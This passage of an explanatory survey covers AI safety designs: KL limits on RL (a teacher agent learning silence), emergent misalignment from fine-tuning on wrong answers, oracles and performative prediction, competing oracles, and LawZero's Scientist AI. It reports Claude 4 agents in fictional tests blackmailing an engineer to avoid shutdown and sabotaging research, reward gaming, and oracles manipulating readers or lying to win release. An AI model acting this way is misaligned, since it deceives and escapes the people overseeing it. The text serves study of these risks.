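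With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and the rating program scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many fit into one episode, and the teacher even switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of its divergence from the base model came in the first few turns, after which the base model was itself likely to continue the silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher couldn't become completely silent, but it used nearly all of the 10 nats to move towards silence.

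Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained base model's teaching to the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak judge by today's standards, but most people would probably also object to a teacher who responds to "I didn't want to bother you" with silence.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do what the base model would do in only about one conversation in 22,000, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to such remarks. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base model but moved more than 10 nats from the people the base model imitates.

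They also made the conversations longer without raising the budget, which lowers the average divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although one might expect the lower average to keep the agent closer to normal teaching. Most of the divergence from going silent occurs once, not with each empty reply, so the researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

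The experiment supports most of the argument but leaves one step untested. In the theorem, the harmful behaviour is simple because "get the most reward" is a short instruction. Silence, the behaviour in the experiment, is simple for a different reason and happened to score well. The experiment does not show that a model would arrive at a complicated, dangerous plan as easily.

### Measuring against a more cautious imitator

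Cohen and colleagues describe the usual penalty as "don't do anything I wouldn't do". They would replace it with a rule against doing anything the person *might not* do. To do this, they would use the imitator that asks for help when its plausible models disagree.

Suppose three equally likely models of an accountant put the chance of a risky transfer at 5%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and the second is correct. An ordinary imitator takes the average, 1.7%, so an agent that always made the transfer would have a divergence of 4.1 nats from the imitator. Its divergence from the real accountant would be 6.9 nats. The cautious imitator uses the lowest of the three probabilities, 0.01%, which raises the agent's divergence from the imitator to 9.2 nats. As long as the correct model remains plausible, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real person does, so an agent that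 stays within a limit on divergence from the imitator also stays within that limit for the person.

Nobody knows how to build a practical version for a language model. A developer could train several models and use the lowest of their probabilities, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same thing. The agent would also sometimes have to stop and ask. Because a strict limit on inhuman behaviour also restricts inhumanly good behaviour, Cohen and colleagues expect performance that is "decently-superhuman" but well short of the best that unrestricted RL could reach.

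### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

All of this assumes that the imitator is worth staying close to. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a small set of demonstrations can make an imitator behave badly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

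Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested how far it extends. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each kind of answer and asked them 44 unrelated questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

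Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment but the matching sets of correct answers didn't, so neither fine-tuning itself nor an unusual amount of code can be the cause. A copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Bad advice had a stronger effect than bad code, which the researchers attributed to how they generated the data. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurd advice, and a human checker would be more likely to miss it.

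The effect doesn't require a large model. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Edward Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

Misalignment can also appear when only part of the dataset is wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, it appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was wrong. They kept the total at 6,000 examples, and they warn that staying below these thresholds isn't necessarily safe, since other researchers have altered models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

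### Why bad advice spreads

Wang and colleagues think the model learned many characters during pretraining, including some nasty ones, and that fine-tuning strengthened one of them. A character who enjoys giving bad advice makes each bad answer about cars more likely, so training on those answers strengthens the whole character, including traits unrelated to cars.

To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They searched its 2.1 million features for those that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. One of these responded most strongly to text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and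 colleagues (2026) did similar experiments on four open models. Strengthening single features raised the rate of misaligned answers in aligned models to as much as 62%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the alignment that earlier training had added. This can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues also found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. That version scored 7% for misalignment before fine-tuning, mostly because of a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The question remains open because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, each explanation rests on a different mixture of data, models and training methods, so nobody has been able to test them against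 one another.

The form of the bad examples also seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents did not reliably cause the effect, while questions and answers made from the same content did. This may be because a document shows the model that somebody gives bad advice, whereas an answer in a conversation shows that the assistant does.

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned model on just 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. But on a broader set of tests, some behaviours didn't return fully to normal. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also reports that common remedies can hide the problem, so that a model behaves well on the usual questions but may still misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues.

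### Reasons carry further than refusals

If a few thousand demonstrations can teach a model to behave badly in general, good demonstrations might teach it to behave well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that whether this works depends heavily on what the demonstrations contain.

Their work began with fictional tests at Anthropic in which Claude 4 models, working as agents, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behavior, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it had used ordinary chat, without the software tools that an agent uses. They think the model, in an unfamiliar setting, fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and continued the scene as a dramatic story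 about an AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude.

The obvious remedy was to show the model similar situations in which the assistant behaves well. The researchers generated about 10,000 of these, then tried several alternatives:

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
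| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, every example showed the right action in a situation much like the test, yet misbehaviour fell by less than a third. In the third row, the assistant also explained why it took the right action. To get these explanations, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules, then removed the instructions before training.

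The last row is the most interesting for distribution shift, because its training data was much less like the test than the data in the row above. The user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the assistant never has to decide whether to blackmail someone. This set was also 28 times smaller, yet it worked as well and gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's principles, the rate went back up to 19%.

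Training a model on cases like the test reduces its misbehaviour on the test but not elsewhere, so the developers lose a warning sign and the model is little safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

Kutasov and colleagues also changed what the model learned before it was trained on any conversations. They trained it on synthetic documents about Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models, and on stories about AI characters who behave well. None of the stories targeted the tests. With a large, well-constructed set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Documents taught the constitution's content better than questions and answers containing the same information. Vetter and colleagues'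 result looks like the reverse, but they were teaching something different. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model takes in facts best from documents and learns how to use them from conversations. Their models also had some ordinary conversational training after the documents.

The benefit lasted through a later round of RL, and the models kept improving. But that RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the earlier training. The researchers don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

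### Where imitation ends and RL begins

Even within Anthropic, it is uncertain how far such results extend. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) judged in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that some training carries over to some distant tests, but most training could still fail to do so. Lindsey also worries that such failures will become harder to detect, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. His team is therefore developing monitors that examine a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues found an early hint that this could work. The feature for dubious characters became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before any of the 44 questions revealed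 a problem.

Emergent misalignment can come from demonstrations alone or from RL alone, so avoiding RL wouldn't rule it out. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded wrong answers, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions too. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as a "bad boy" or as AntiGPT. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written demonstration, so the researchers suspect that the malicious character was already in the model and that little information was needed to bring it out.

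The effect of RL also depends on the imitation-trained model it starts from. Under RL, the version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. No such difference appeared when the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on demonstrations. The team attributes the contrast to RL working on answers the model writes itself, which means it can only strengthen what the model already tends to do. By the same logic, improving the demonstrations changes the tendencies RL can strengthen, and fixing a bad grader protects what the demonstrations taught.

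This complicates any plan to regulate long-term planning agents strictly and imitators lightly. A language model can be an imitator with a little RL or a lot, so a regulator would need a way to tell when it had stopped being an imitator. KL divergence from the base model is the natural measure, but it could miss a large change in behavior, since the silent teacher was only 20 nats from its base model.

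## Oracles: answers that change what they predict

Developers could build an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, instead of controlling how far training moves a system away from human behaviour. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave an early analysis of this idea in *Thinking inside the box*, looking for a way to use AI systems that might be more intelligent than people and have flawed goals. An oracle might predict a wheat shortage, but it couldn't buy up the harvest to make its prediction come true. However, they warned that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

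One challenge is that an oracle's answers affect the world by influencing the people who read them. If the oracle predicts a wheat shortage, readers may hoard flour and cause one. A prediction that changes the outcome it is about is called performative. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) credits Perdomo and colleagues with introducing the concept to machine learning, but economists had discussed the problem long before. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be correct.

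A human forecaster usually causes such effects by accident. An oracle trained to get high scores might cause them because they raise its score.

### How to reward an honest forecast

Developers can train an oracle with a proper scoring rule, under which an honest forecast has the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. A common example is the quadratic rule. If the oracle answers o and the true value turns out to be F, then

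score = −(F − o)²

Suppose the oracle believes that there is a 70% chance of rain, and F is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If it answers 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it exaggerates and answers 0.9, or hedges and answers 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.25. In general,

E[ −(F − o)² ] = −Var(F) − (E[F] − o)²

Var(F), the variance, measures how widely F spreads around its average. The oracle can't change the weather, so it can only improve its score by answering E[F], the expected value, which makes the last term zero. But if its answer affects F, it can also improve its score by making F easier to predict.

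### An oracle scored only when nobody reads it

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed two oracles meant to be safe however intelligent they are. In their model, the oracle is perfectly confined, so it can affect the world only through its answers. The model also includes at least one possible answer that would lead people to release the oracle, and release would bring the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would therefore give such an answer whatever the question.

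Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove this incentive, but the oracle would then have no reason to give a useful answer either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle gets around this by occasionally hiding an answer from everyone, at random. They call this an erasure. When an erasure happens, an automatic system records the answer, waits to see what happens in the world and scores the oracle. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. If E stands for an erasure and S for a proper scoring rule,

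expected reward = P(E) × E[ S(F, o) | E ]

Answers that people read earn no reward, so they don't appear in this formula, and an answer that led to the oracle's release would earn none either. When an erasure happens, nobody reads o, so o can't affect F, as a proper scoring rule requires. The best answer is therefore E[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The probability of an erasure only scales the reward, so erasures can be rare without changing which answer is best.

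Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast influenced investors and customers, so that

actual profit = 0.7 × (profit if nobody reads the forecast) + 0.6 × (forecast)

Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody read the forecast, and 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, or 4.2 + 0.6x, if people read a forecast of x. The counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, but once people read this, the company makes 7.8. Publishing 7.8 instead would raise the profit to 8.88, so correcting the forecast once doesn't make it accurate. A published forecast is accurate only if x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. An oracle scored on its published forecasts would answer 10.5 and have no error.

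In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. This shows that the training signal teaches the intended answer. The experiment doesn't test whether the design prevents manipulation, because the network was too simple to plan any. The argument assumes that training makes the oracle pursue its reward. If the oracle learned a different goal, influencing its readers might serve that goal.

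### What a counterfactual oracle can't tell its readers

The counterfactual oracle is most useful when its answer has little effect on the outcome, as when it forecasts next month's rainfall. It can also give a useful warning. If it predicts that a hospital will have far more visitors than usual, managers can bring in more staff, and it doesn't matter that the forecast ignores their response.

A prediction of what would happen if nobody read the answer is less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen after they read it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. The chance of success if nobody reads the answer therefore no longer applies once she has read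 it.

The automatic system must also be able to check the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer accurately only if, whenever an erasure happens, somebody tests the treatment without having seen the forecast. If doctors would try the treatment only after a favourable forecast, an erasure would leave no result to score the forecast against. The same problem arises with a request for a new design or plan, because nobody can carry it out without reading it.

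People also have to go without an answer whenever one is erased. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first may take this into account and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The first oracle's prediction then depends on a prediction that influences events, which the design was meant to avoid.

Rare erasures also give the oracle little to learn from. If one answer in 100 is hidden, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. Developers can get more from each erasure by asking several questions at once and adding up the scores.

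*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a version without real erasures, in which the user asks how likely an event is, assuming the answer is deleted immediately. This is easier to run, but if the assumption contradicts the system's training data, any probability could look valid. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle can learn from real cases in which its answer went unread.

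### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe. In the extreme case it can only answer "yes" or "no", and neither word is likely to persuade anybody to release it. For a longer list, developers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

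People read every answer and act on it before the oracle gets its reward. Suppose the list contains ten shares and the developers want to know which will do best over the next week. They can reward the oracle with 1 if its choice comes first, 0 if it comes last, and a value in between otherwise.

The developers can even ask questions that have no obvious right answer. If they want to know which research project to support, they can fund both the oracle's choice and one picked at random, then judge which went better. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one can help with decisions that depend on its advice.

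Developers must score each answer separately, and the oracle must maximize only the score for its current answer. An oracle that maximized its total score over many questions could give a series of individually harmless answers that together made up a dangerous message. Two oracles could also produce such a message between them. Suppose developers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can only check the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both of them released.

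An answer chosen from a short list can still make itself true. If the oracle names a share, investors may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. They consider the worst questions those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

### Three honest forecasts of a bank run

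Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example of such a question. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which many customers rush to withdraw their money. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw theirs. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

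p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The second term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%. Each of these forecasts is honest, in that it matches what the AI should believe after announcing it. To compare them, we can rescale the quadratic rule so that a perfect forecast scores 1. This gives a score of 1 − 2(x − p)², where x is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected score |
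|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The bank's customers would much rather hear 10% than 90%, but the two forecasts score equally well because they leave the same amount of uncertainty. A forecast of 100% gets the best score, even though it is dishonest and makes a run almost certain. The AI can arrive at that forecast just by taking account of how readers will react, without any dislike of the bank.

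Restricting the AI to "yes" and "no" wouldn't help here. If readers treat "yes" like a forecast of 100% and "no" like a forecast of 0%, "yes" will be right 94.6% of the time and "no" only 91.9%, so a low-bandwidth oracle would say "yes".

A counterfactual oracle would do better. Suppose the chance of a run is 20% if nobody reads the forecast. The oracle would announce 20%, and the readers' reaction would lower the true chance to about 16%. The forecast would be slightly wrong, but the oracle would have no reason to cause a run.

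### Why the best score rarely goes to an honest forecast

The bank run isn't an unusual case. A strictly proper scoring rule gives the honest forecast a better expected score than any other when forecasts don't affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule, there are situations where forecasts do affect outcomes, only one forecast is honest, and a dishonest one scores better. They also show that if the relation between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

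Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a simple case that shows why. Announcing a forecast moves the true probability a fraction α of the way towards it. If the probability would otherwise have been p, the best forecast under the quadratic rule is

p + α(2p − 1) / (2 − 4α)

as long as α is below a half and the result lies between 0 and 1. With p at 70% and α at 0.2, the oracle should announce 76.7%. The true probability then rises to 71.3%, so the forecast is more than five points too high. For a small exaggeration, the penalty for being wrong grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from a more predictable outcome grows in direct proportion to it. Some exaggeration therefore always pays, unless p is exactly 50%, 0% or 100%.

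The direction of the error depends on how people react. Chan also models elections in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home and makes the result closer. Forecasts near 0% or 100% then make the outcome harder to predict, so the oracle does better by moving its forecast towards 50%.

To see how large such errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.1, which is about the same as one probability being seven percentage points too high and another seven too low. The situations were artificial and the reactions simple, so this figure is only a rough guide.

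A better scoring rule can help with yes-or-no questions. If there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a rule that keeps the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. But the rule must penalise the same mistake much more heavily at some probabilities than at others, an imbalance that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A system trained this way might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. Even a rule that ensures near-honesty favours either the highest or the lowest of several honest forecasts, regardless of the effect on the bank.

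Chan suggests paying a human expert a fixed salary and auditing their forecasts, with an expected fine that grows as the forecast gets further from the truth. The expert then gains nothing from a predictable world. But it is unclear how to fine an AI system, and the auditor needs an independent way to tell when a forecast is wrong.

### Training that doesn't choose among honest forecasts

The problem comes from choosing a forecast for its effect on the outcome as well as its accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that avoid this by holding the outcome's probability fixed while they adjust the forecast. In the bank example, a developer could look at how often runs followed the last forecast, use that frequency as the next forecast, and repeat. If the first forecast were 50%, the next would be 47.6%, and later ones would fall towards 10%. If the first were 70%, the next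 would be 71.8%, and later ones would rise towards 90%.

Both sequences end at an honest forecast, and neither favours a run for its predictability. But the second still ends with a run that is 90% likely. An honest forecast gives readers accurate information without ensuring an outcome they'd want. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* describes another limitation of honest forecasts, which can exactly match the probabilities they bring about and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

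Ordinary training on a fixed archive also gives no direct reward for influencing events, but Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists ways an oracle might still learn to influence them. It might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. Developers might accidentally reward influence by keeping the most accurate of several versions, as with the driving system that stayed on quiet roads. An oracle trained only on history might also recognise, once in use, that it can now affect what it forecasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a more direct approach, which is to train a predictor to have no preferences about outcomes.

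Heitzig objects to letting the oracle choose among honest forecasts at all, because a capable system could use that freedom to bring about outcomes that suit it. In his start-up example, a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would be accurate if the oracle gave it. He proposes that the oracle instead report a range, calculated by a rule its designers fix in advance. This must be the smallest range that meets two conditions. It must include the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, and it must stay correct if the founder acts on any narrower part of it.

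Suppose the chance of success is 40% if the oracle stays silent. If people's reactions to a range are never more extreme than their reactions to the numbers in it, the oracle's answer is 10% to 40%, where 40% is the starting point and 10% is where repeated honest forecasts would lead. Heitzig also offers a version whose range includes every honest forecast, here 10% to 90%.

This removes the choice, but it gives the founder a less precise answer. A range of 10% to 90% gives her very little information, and the narrower range leaves out the possibility that a confident forecast would have brought success. The method also requires good predictions of how people would react to reports that the oracle never makes. Heitzig leaves open how to learn these predictions, since we can only observe the result of the report that the oracle actually gives.

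### Lying about the option nobody tries

Another approach is to ask the oracle what would happen under each action the reader might take. Forecasts affect the world mainly by changing the reader's decision, so a forecast that already assumes a decision should have little further effect on the outcome it predicts. But the oracle can now manipulate which action the reader chooses.

Hudson retells an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which we can adapt to a medical choice. A patient has a 50% chance of recovery with treatment A and 25% with treatment B. A doctor asks an oracle for both probabilities and picks the treatment with the higher one. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the patient's actual outcome under that treatment.

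If the oracle is honest, the doctor picks A, and the expected score is

0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5 = −0.69

Suppose the oracle instead claims that A has only a 20% chance of success and tells the truth about B. The doctor picks B, and the expected score rises to

0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 = −0.56

The oracle scores higher by lying because B's result is easier to predict, even though the patient probably won't recover with B. Nobody will catch the lie, because the doctor never tries A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule removes this incentive for a single oracle if the doctor always picks the treatment that looks best and the rule treats all outcomes alike.

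Earlier researchers found two partial solutions. The doctor could sometimes pick a treatment at random, so that the oracle's claim about any treatment might be tested. But few doctors would agree to give a patient a treatment they expected to be fatal, even rarely. Alternatively, the oracle's reward could depend on how good the result is for the patient, but then somebody has to write down what counts as good, which brings back the problem of specifying a reward function.

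### Two oracles scored against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask two oracles and give each its own score minus the other's. For each treatment, the doctor believes whichever forecast is more hopeful, then picks the treatment that looks best. Suppose the second oracle is honest. The first can't gain by lying:

| First oracle's report | Doctor picks | First oracle's own score | Second oracle's own score | First oracle's reward |
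|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Claims A works 20% of the time | A | −0.92 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| Claims B works 60% of the time | B | −0.81 | −0.56 | −0.25 |

Steering the doctor towards a predictable treatment no longer helps an oracle, because it raises both oracles' scores by the same amount. The oracles can't gain from agreeing to lie either. If both claimed that A works 20% of the time, the doctor would pick B and each would get a reward of zero. Either one could then tell the truth about A, lead the doctor to pick it and raise its own reward to 0.22.

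Hudson proves that whenever neither oracle can gain by changing its report, the doctor picks the best treatment and both forecasts for that treatment are honest. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring guarantees that result. The right incentives are therefore very unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

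The proof assumes that both oracles know the true probabilities. If one knew more than the other about treatment B, it could expect to win by a larger margin on B, so it might steer the doctor towards that treatment. Hudson considers this less of a concern when the two forecasts come from the same model, but leaves a proof for oracles with different information to later work. The oracles also have only a weak reason to be honest about treatments that the doctor doesn't pick, since lying about them is penalised only if the lie is large enough for the other oracle to exploit.

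The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson imagines a professor who asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants. If he hasn't said what he would order, an oracle could predict a bad meal at one of them, and he might then order something cheap there and not enjoy it. A detailed list may be very long, but the doctor or professor can search it by repeatedly asking the oracles to compare its two halves and keeping the better one. For a million options, this takes about 20 comparisons.

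Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately rewarded the networks for the effect of their forecasts on a simulated decision-maker's choice. Networks trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, because they steered the decision-maker towards actions with predictable outcomes. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving.

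In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker. Removing the reward for manipulation made them more honest, but making two different forecasts from the same network compete made them even more honest, and did so faster. He suspects this is because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions. The results remained when he changed the scoring rule and the way the decision-maker combined the forecasts. These results are encouraging, but the networks had no real people to persuade and could influence the world only through the decision-maker's choice among eight actions.

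### Language models that choose what to mention

An oracle can also mislead by leaving things out. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, adapted the idea of competing oracles to this problem and tested it on language models. They give the example of a manager who can keep an old software system or install a new one:

| Outcome | Value to the manager | Chance with old system | Chance with new system |
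|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

With all the information, the manager should keep the old system, which is worth 7.6 on average against 7.45 for the new one. Suppose an oracle reports only the total chance of failure, 30% for the old system and 25% for the new. If the manager assumes that minor and major failures are equally likely, the old system seems to be worth 7.1 and the new one 7.825, so the manager installs the new one. Every number in the report is true, but the report omits the new system's high risk of a major failure.

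Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single oracle give the simplest report that contains everything relevant to the decision. With two oracles, the first gives a report and the second may add detail. Both are rewarded for simplicity, but if the added detail changes the decision, the second oracle gets a large reward and the first a large penalty. The first oracle therefore does best by leaving out only what wouldn't change the manager's decision.

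To try this with language models, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, decide which of two programs was better. Sonnet couldn't see the programs, only the results of tests that Opus chose. When the researchers simply asked for tests, Opus supplied nearly 14 on average. When they insisted on simplicity, it supplied just under two, but Sonnet made worse decisions. Prompts that told Opus to act as if it were playing the two-oracle game led to fewer tests and better decisions than the ordinary prompts. Because no second oracle took part, this shows that Opus could work out what the game rewards and act accordingly, not that competition had trained it to be honest.

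The researchers also trained eight open models with rewards from a version of the game. Six learned to use fewer tests. Accuracy stayed about the same for most of the eight but fell significantly for one. Medium-sized models improved the most, while the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, used more tests than before, probably because the task was too hard for it.

These experiments avoid the problem in the bank example, because choosing a test doesn't change whether a program works. A language model that forecast a bank run would be predicting the behavior of customers who read its forecast, and its reward would depend on what they did next.

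## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

An oracle has an incentive to influence its readers if its training depends on what they do with its answers. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is designing Scientist AI, a system that would have no such incentive. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of neural networks, founded LawZero in 2025 and directs its research. The core of Scientist AI is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

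Bengio and colleagues set out the design in July 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue mathematically that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They use "disinterested" to mean that the Predictor has no stake in what its answers cause.

### From a forum post to a withheld answer

Suppose a man with epilepsy writes on a forum, "This drug stopped my seizures." A language model trained on the post learns to write similar sentences. Scientist AI begins by turning the post into a record that a certain person wrote those words on a certain site on a certain date. The record is true even if the drug is useless or the man is lying. LawZero calls this step contextualisation and the record a communication act.

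Nearly all ordinary text enters the training data in this form. A separate syntax marks facts, which include direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems. The seizure counts from a clinical trial could enter as facts, while a doctor's opinion of the trial would enter as something the doctor said.

The next step is to estimate the probability that the drug works. No record establishes whether it does, so training treats "the drug stops seizures" as a possible hidden cause of what people wrote. A component called the Explainer proposes such causes, and one of them must always be that the claim is true. It might also propose that the man's seizures would have stopped anyway, or that the manufacturer paid him. The Predictor gives each proposal a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to explain the data better.

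The ideal result is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from combining a prior with all the data. Suppose the drug has a 20% prior chance of working, and the man would write his post with a probability of 60% if it works and 30% if it doesn't. After the post, the probability that the drug works is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 1/3

If a trial then gives a result 20 times as likely for a useless drug as for one that works, the probability falls to 1/41, or about 2%. But a thousand copies of the post would hardly change the probability, because copying explains them whether or not the drug works. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would repeat the claim, whereas the Predictor would mostly learn about the people who make it.

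The last step decides whether to release the answer. Suppose there has been no trial yet, and a reader asks whether the drug works. The code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, gets the answer of one third. It then asks the same network how likely a particular harm is if it releases that number, and how likely the harm is if it gives no answer. The harm might be that somebody gives up their prescribed medicine and dies. The scaffold calculates

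increase in risk = log( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − log( p₀ / (1 − p₀) )

where p₁ is the chance of harm with the answer and p₀ is the chance without it. If the answer raises the chance from 2% to 6%, the increase is about 1.1, which means that the odds of harm roughly triple. If the designers have set the limit at 0.5, the reader sees only the symbol "noprediction". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also puts the chance that this answer causes harm at 30%, so the scaffold withholds it.

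This rule treats giving no answer as the cautious choice. That's reasonable when the reader is only curious, but a doctor whose patient is having a seizure may need the number.

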